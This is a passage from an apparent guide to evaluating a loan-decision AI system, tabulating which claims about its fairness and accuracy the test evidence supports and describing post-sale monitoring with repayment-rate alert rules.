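| The order of the bank accounts does not affect the decision | No violations in 3,000 tests | Supported for this lender's applicants, with a violation rate below 0.1% |
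| A higher income never raises the predicted risk | 3 violations in 3,000 tests | Unsupported; "raises it for fewer than 0.3% of applicants" would be supported |
| Typing errors rarely change the decision | Violation rates of 0.2% for errors used in training and 3% for errors held back | Partly supported |
| The applicant's recorded sex does not affect the decision | No violations in 3,000 tests | Supported, with the same limit as for the bank accounts |
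| The system does not discriminate against women | The same 3,000 tests | Partly supported; they cover direct discrimination only |
| The system is 90% accurate for applicants this lender accepted | 360 of 400 predictions were right | Supported, with a margin of about 3 percentage points |
| It is 90% accurate for self-employed applicants this lender accepted | 18 of 20 predictions were right | Partly supported; the true figure could be from 68% to 99% |
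| It is 90% accurate for all applicants | No labels for refused applicants | Unsupported; the labelled data allow 36% to 96% |
| It is equally accurate at other lenders | None | Unsupported |

If the system is a simple scorecard, which adds up points for each answer, the provider can prove the income claim rather than just test it, by checking that no income band earns fewer points than the band below it. The proof covers every applicant, provided that income affects the score in no other way and the software applies the scorecard correctly. With a more complex model, the provider has to repair the fault behind the three violations or make a weaker claim.

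The paired test for sex provides little evidence if the system never receives the applicant's sex, because the system will always pass. Whether or not the system receives it, the provider still has to compare refusal rates for men and women.

More relation tests would reduce the uncertainty about the bank accounts or typing errors but would not provide the missing labels for refused applicants. The provider should delete the last two claims or replace them with a statement of what it does not know.

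### What monitoring after sale must supply

Some of the missing evidence becomes available once lenders use the system. The contracts that give the provider access to repayment records should also cover refusals and changes in who applies. With the lenders' permission, and where data-protection law allows, the provider can run relation tests on copies of real applications without affecting anybody's decision.

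The provider has to compare the system's accuracy in use with its accuracy on the same kind of prediction among the labelled applicants. The 90% figure covers predictions of both repayment and default. In use, the lender refuses everyone the system predicts will default, so repayment data can show only whether predictions of repayment were right. Suppose the system predicted repayment for 350 of the 400 labelled applicants, and 322 of them (92%) repaid. The other 50 predictions were of default, and 38 were right, which gives 360 correct predictions in total, or 90%.

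Before the sale, the provider could then set a rule to investigate if fewer than 359 of the first 400 completed loans are repaid. If the true repayment rate is still 92% and borrowers default independently, this rule would cause a false alert about 4% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 87%, the provider would notice about 94% of the time. An alert does not necessarily mean the system has become worse, so the provider has to look for the cause before changing the model.

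These figures show only which borrowers the system wrongly accepted. Only loans to randomly chosen refused applicants, like the 200 suggested earlier, would show how many reliable applicants it refuses. The provider should arrange such loans with at least one lender before the sale, because otherwise years of monitoring could produce no evidence about refused applicants.
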